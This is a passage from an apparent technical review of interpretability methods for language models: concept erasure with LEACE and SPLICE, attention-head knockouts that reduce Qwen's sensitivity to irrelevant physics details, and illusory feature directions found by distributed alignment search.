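| Oblique projection, *p* and *d* known | *v* | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| LEACE | *v* − 0.9*s* | 57.9% | 100% | 60.0% |
| SPLICE | 10.95*v* − 9.85*s* | 98.6% | 100% | 98.6% |

SPLICE has the highest average here because it enlarges what LEACE leaves behind. The output is 1.1 for a cow on grass and 20.8 for a cow on a beach, so grass now counts strongly against a cow. In a real network, the edit would also enlarge unrelated variation in the activations, which this example leaves out.

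Holstege and colleagues also proved that the choice between LEACE and SPLICE makes no difference if someone refits a linear output layer afterwards without a penalty on large weights. Both methods remove the same direction, and refitting can rescale whatever remains. The choice matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in language models and as they do in SWEET. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE did better than earlier methods on the professional biographies of Bias in Bios and on a test of gender stereotypes in pronouns.

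Weakening the guarantee can also protect the valid feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes removing a concept across all the data from removing it only within each class. Comparing examples within one class gives the shortcut's own direction, as in the two-neuron network. After within-class removal, a linear classifier can still guess the grass from the presence of a cow, but a network that has to recognise cows could hardly prevent that.

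The token-level comparison in SWEET follows the same principle, because both runs use the same problem and reasoning text. The sequence-level comparison follows it only partly, because it always contrasts a right solution with a wrong one.

### One attention head and a physics distractor

Sometimes removing a whole unit loses few correct predictions, so there is no need to remove only one direction from it. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used computer algebra to verify that the detail cannot affect the answer. The problems in one set are about an object's kinetic energy and differ only in the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to this answer was almost two thirds lower with the largest floor area than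 with the smallest.

Mishra and colleagues called a set sensitive if changing the detail lowered the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 sets in the main analysis were sensitive in Qwen, and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest drops came when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. For example, one problem whose answer is 6.928 mentioned a torque of 6.9 newton metres in a separate machine.

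They then disabled four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen while it processed the problem. On 20 strongly sensitive sets, this more than cancelled the drop, and head 11 accounted for nearly all of the effect. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on 40 other sets went from 0.700 to 0.713, a difference of at most two answers, so the heads seem unnecessary for solving such problems. Mishra and colleagues reported accuracy only on physics.

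After the knockout, however, the model still responded to the detail, a number it should ignore. Knocking out head 11 alone scored 1.85 on a scale where 1 means that the drop has disappeared. The detail now raised the probability of the right answer by most of the amount it had previously lowered it. This result would count as a success if only drops were measured.

The result is also narrow. The same knockout worked on five sets with a different kind of irrelevant quantity, but on only one of five sets where the detail was a change of units. The corresponding experiments found no reliable effect in Llama or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A steadier probability also doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. Qwen was wrong in all four versions of the torque example.

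### Directions that the model does not use

Finding a direction that controls an answer does not prove that the model uses it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a direction representing a given feature. It replaces the part of one input's activation along a candidate direction with the corresponding part from another input, and adjusts the direction until these swaps change the output as changing the feature should.

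They illustrate the problem with a model that makes verbs agree in number. Suppose it has an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject is a man and 1 when the subject is a woman, and nothing else in the model uses it. Another direction, *n*, controls whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so they have the same value of *n*, say 0. The search can choose a direction halfway between the gender neuron and *n*. Writing activations as (gender, *n*), replacing the man's component along this direction with the woman's changes his activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This raises *n* by 1, so the verb may become plural, and gender then appears to control the verb although the model never connects them.

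Sutter and colleagues found such a combination in a real model, Pythia-1B, where swaps based on the subject's gender changed whether the verb was singular or plural. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B while looking for the carried 1 in additions such as 27 + 64. Swaps in a two-dimensional part of the activations changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting this part left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unedited model and for deletions of random parts of the same size. They point out that other components might have compensated, so the small loss is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use these directions.

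The two searches needed a slightly more flexible method than the usual one, which only rotates the activations, because the swaps worked much less well with rotations alone. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions, and suspect that probes and sparse autoencoder features can also join unrelated directions.

SWEET computes its directions from average differences, without adjusting them to produce a desired answer, so it avoids this problem. But a direction that distinguishes problems with and without an irrelevant fact can also, for unrelated reasons, influence how long or how carefully the model reasons. In that case the edit could raise accuracy without removing the cause of the original errors. Shifting the activations by a fixed amount along the sequence-level direction raised accuracy with irrelevant facts from 53.7% to about 60%,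 more than half of the full gain. Mean replacement along *d* would help separate the two explanations, because it would keep any constant contribution along that direction. If most of the gain disappeared, the edit would have worked mainly by changing how the model reasons in general.
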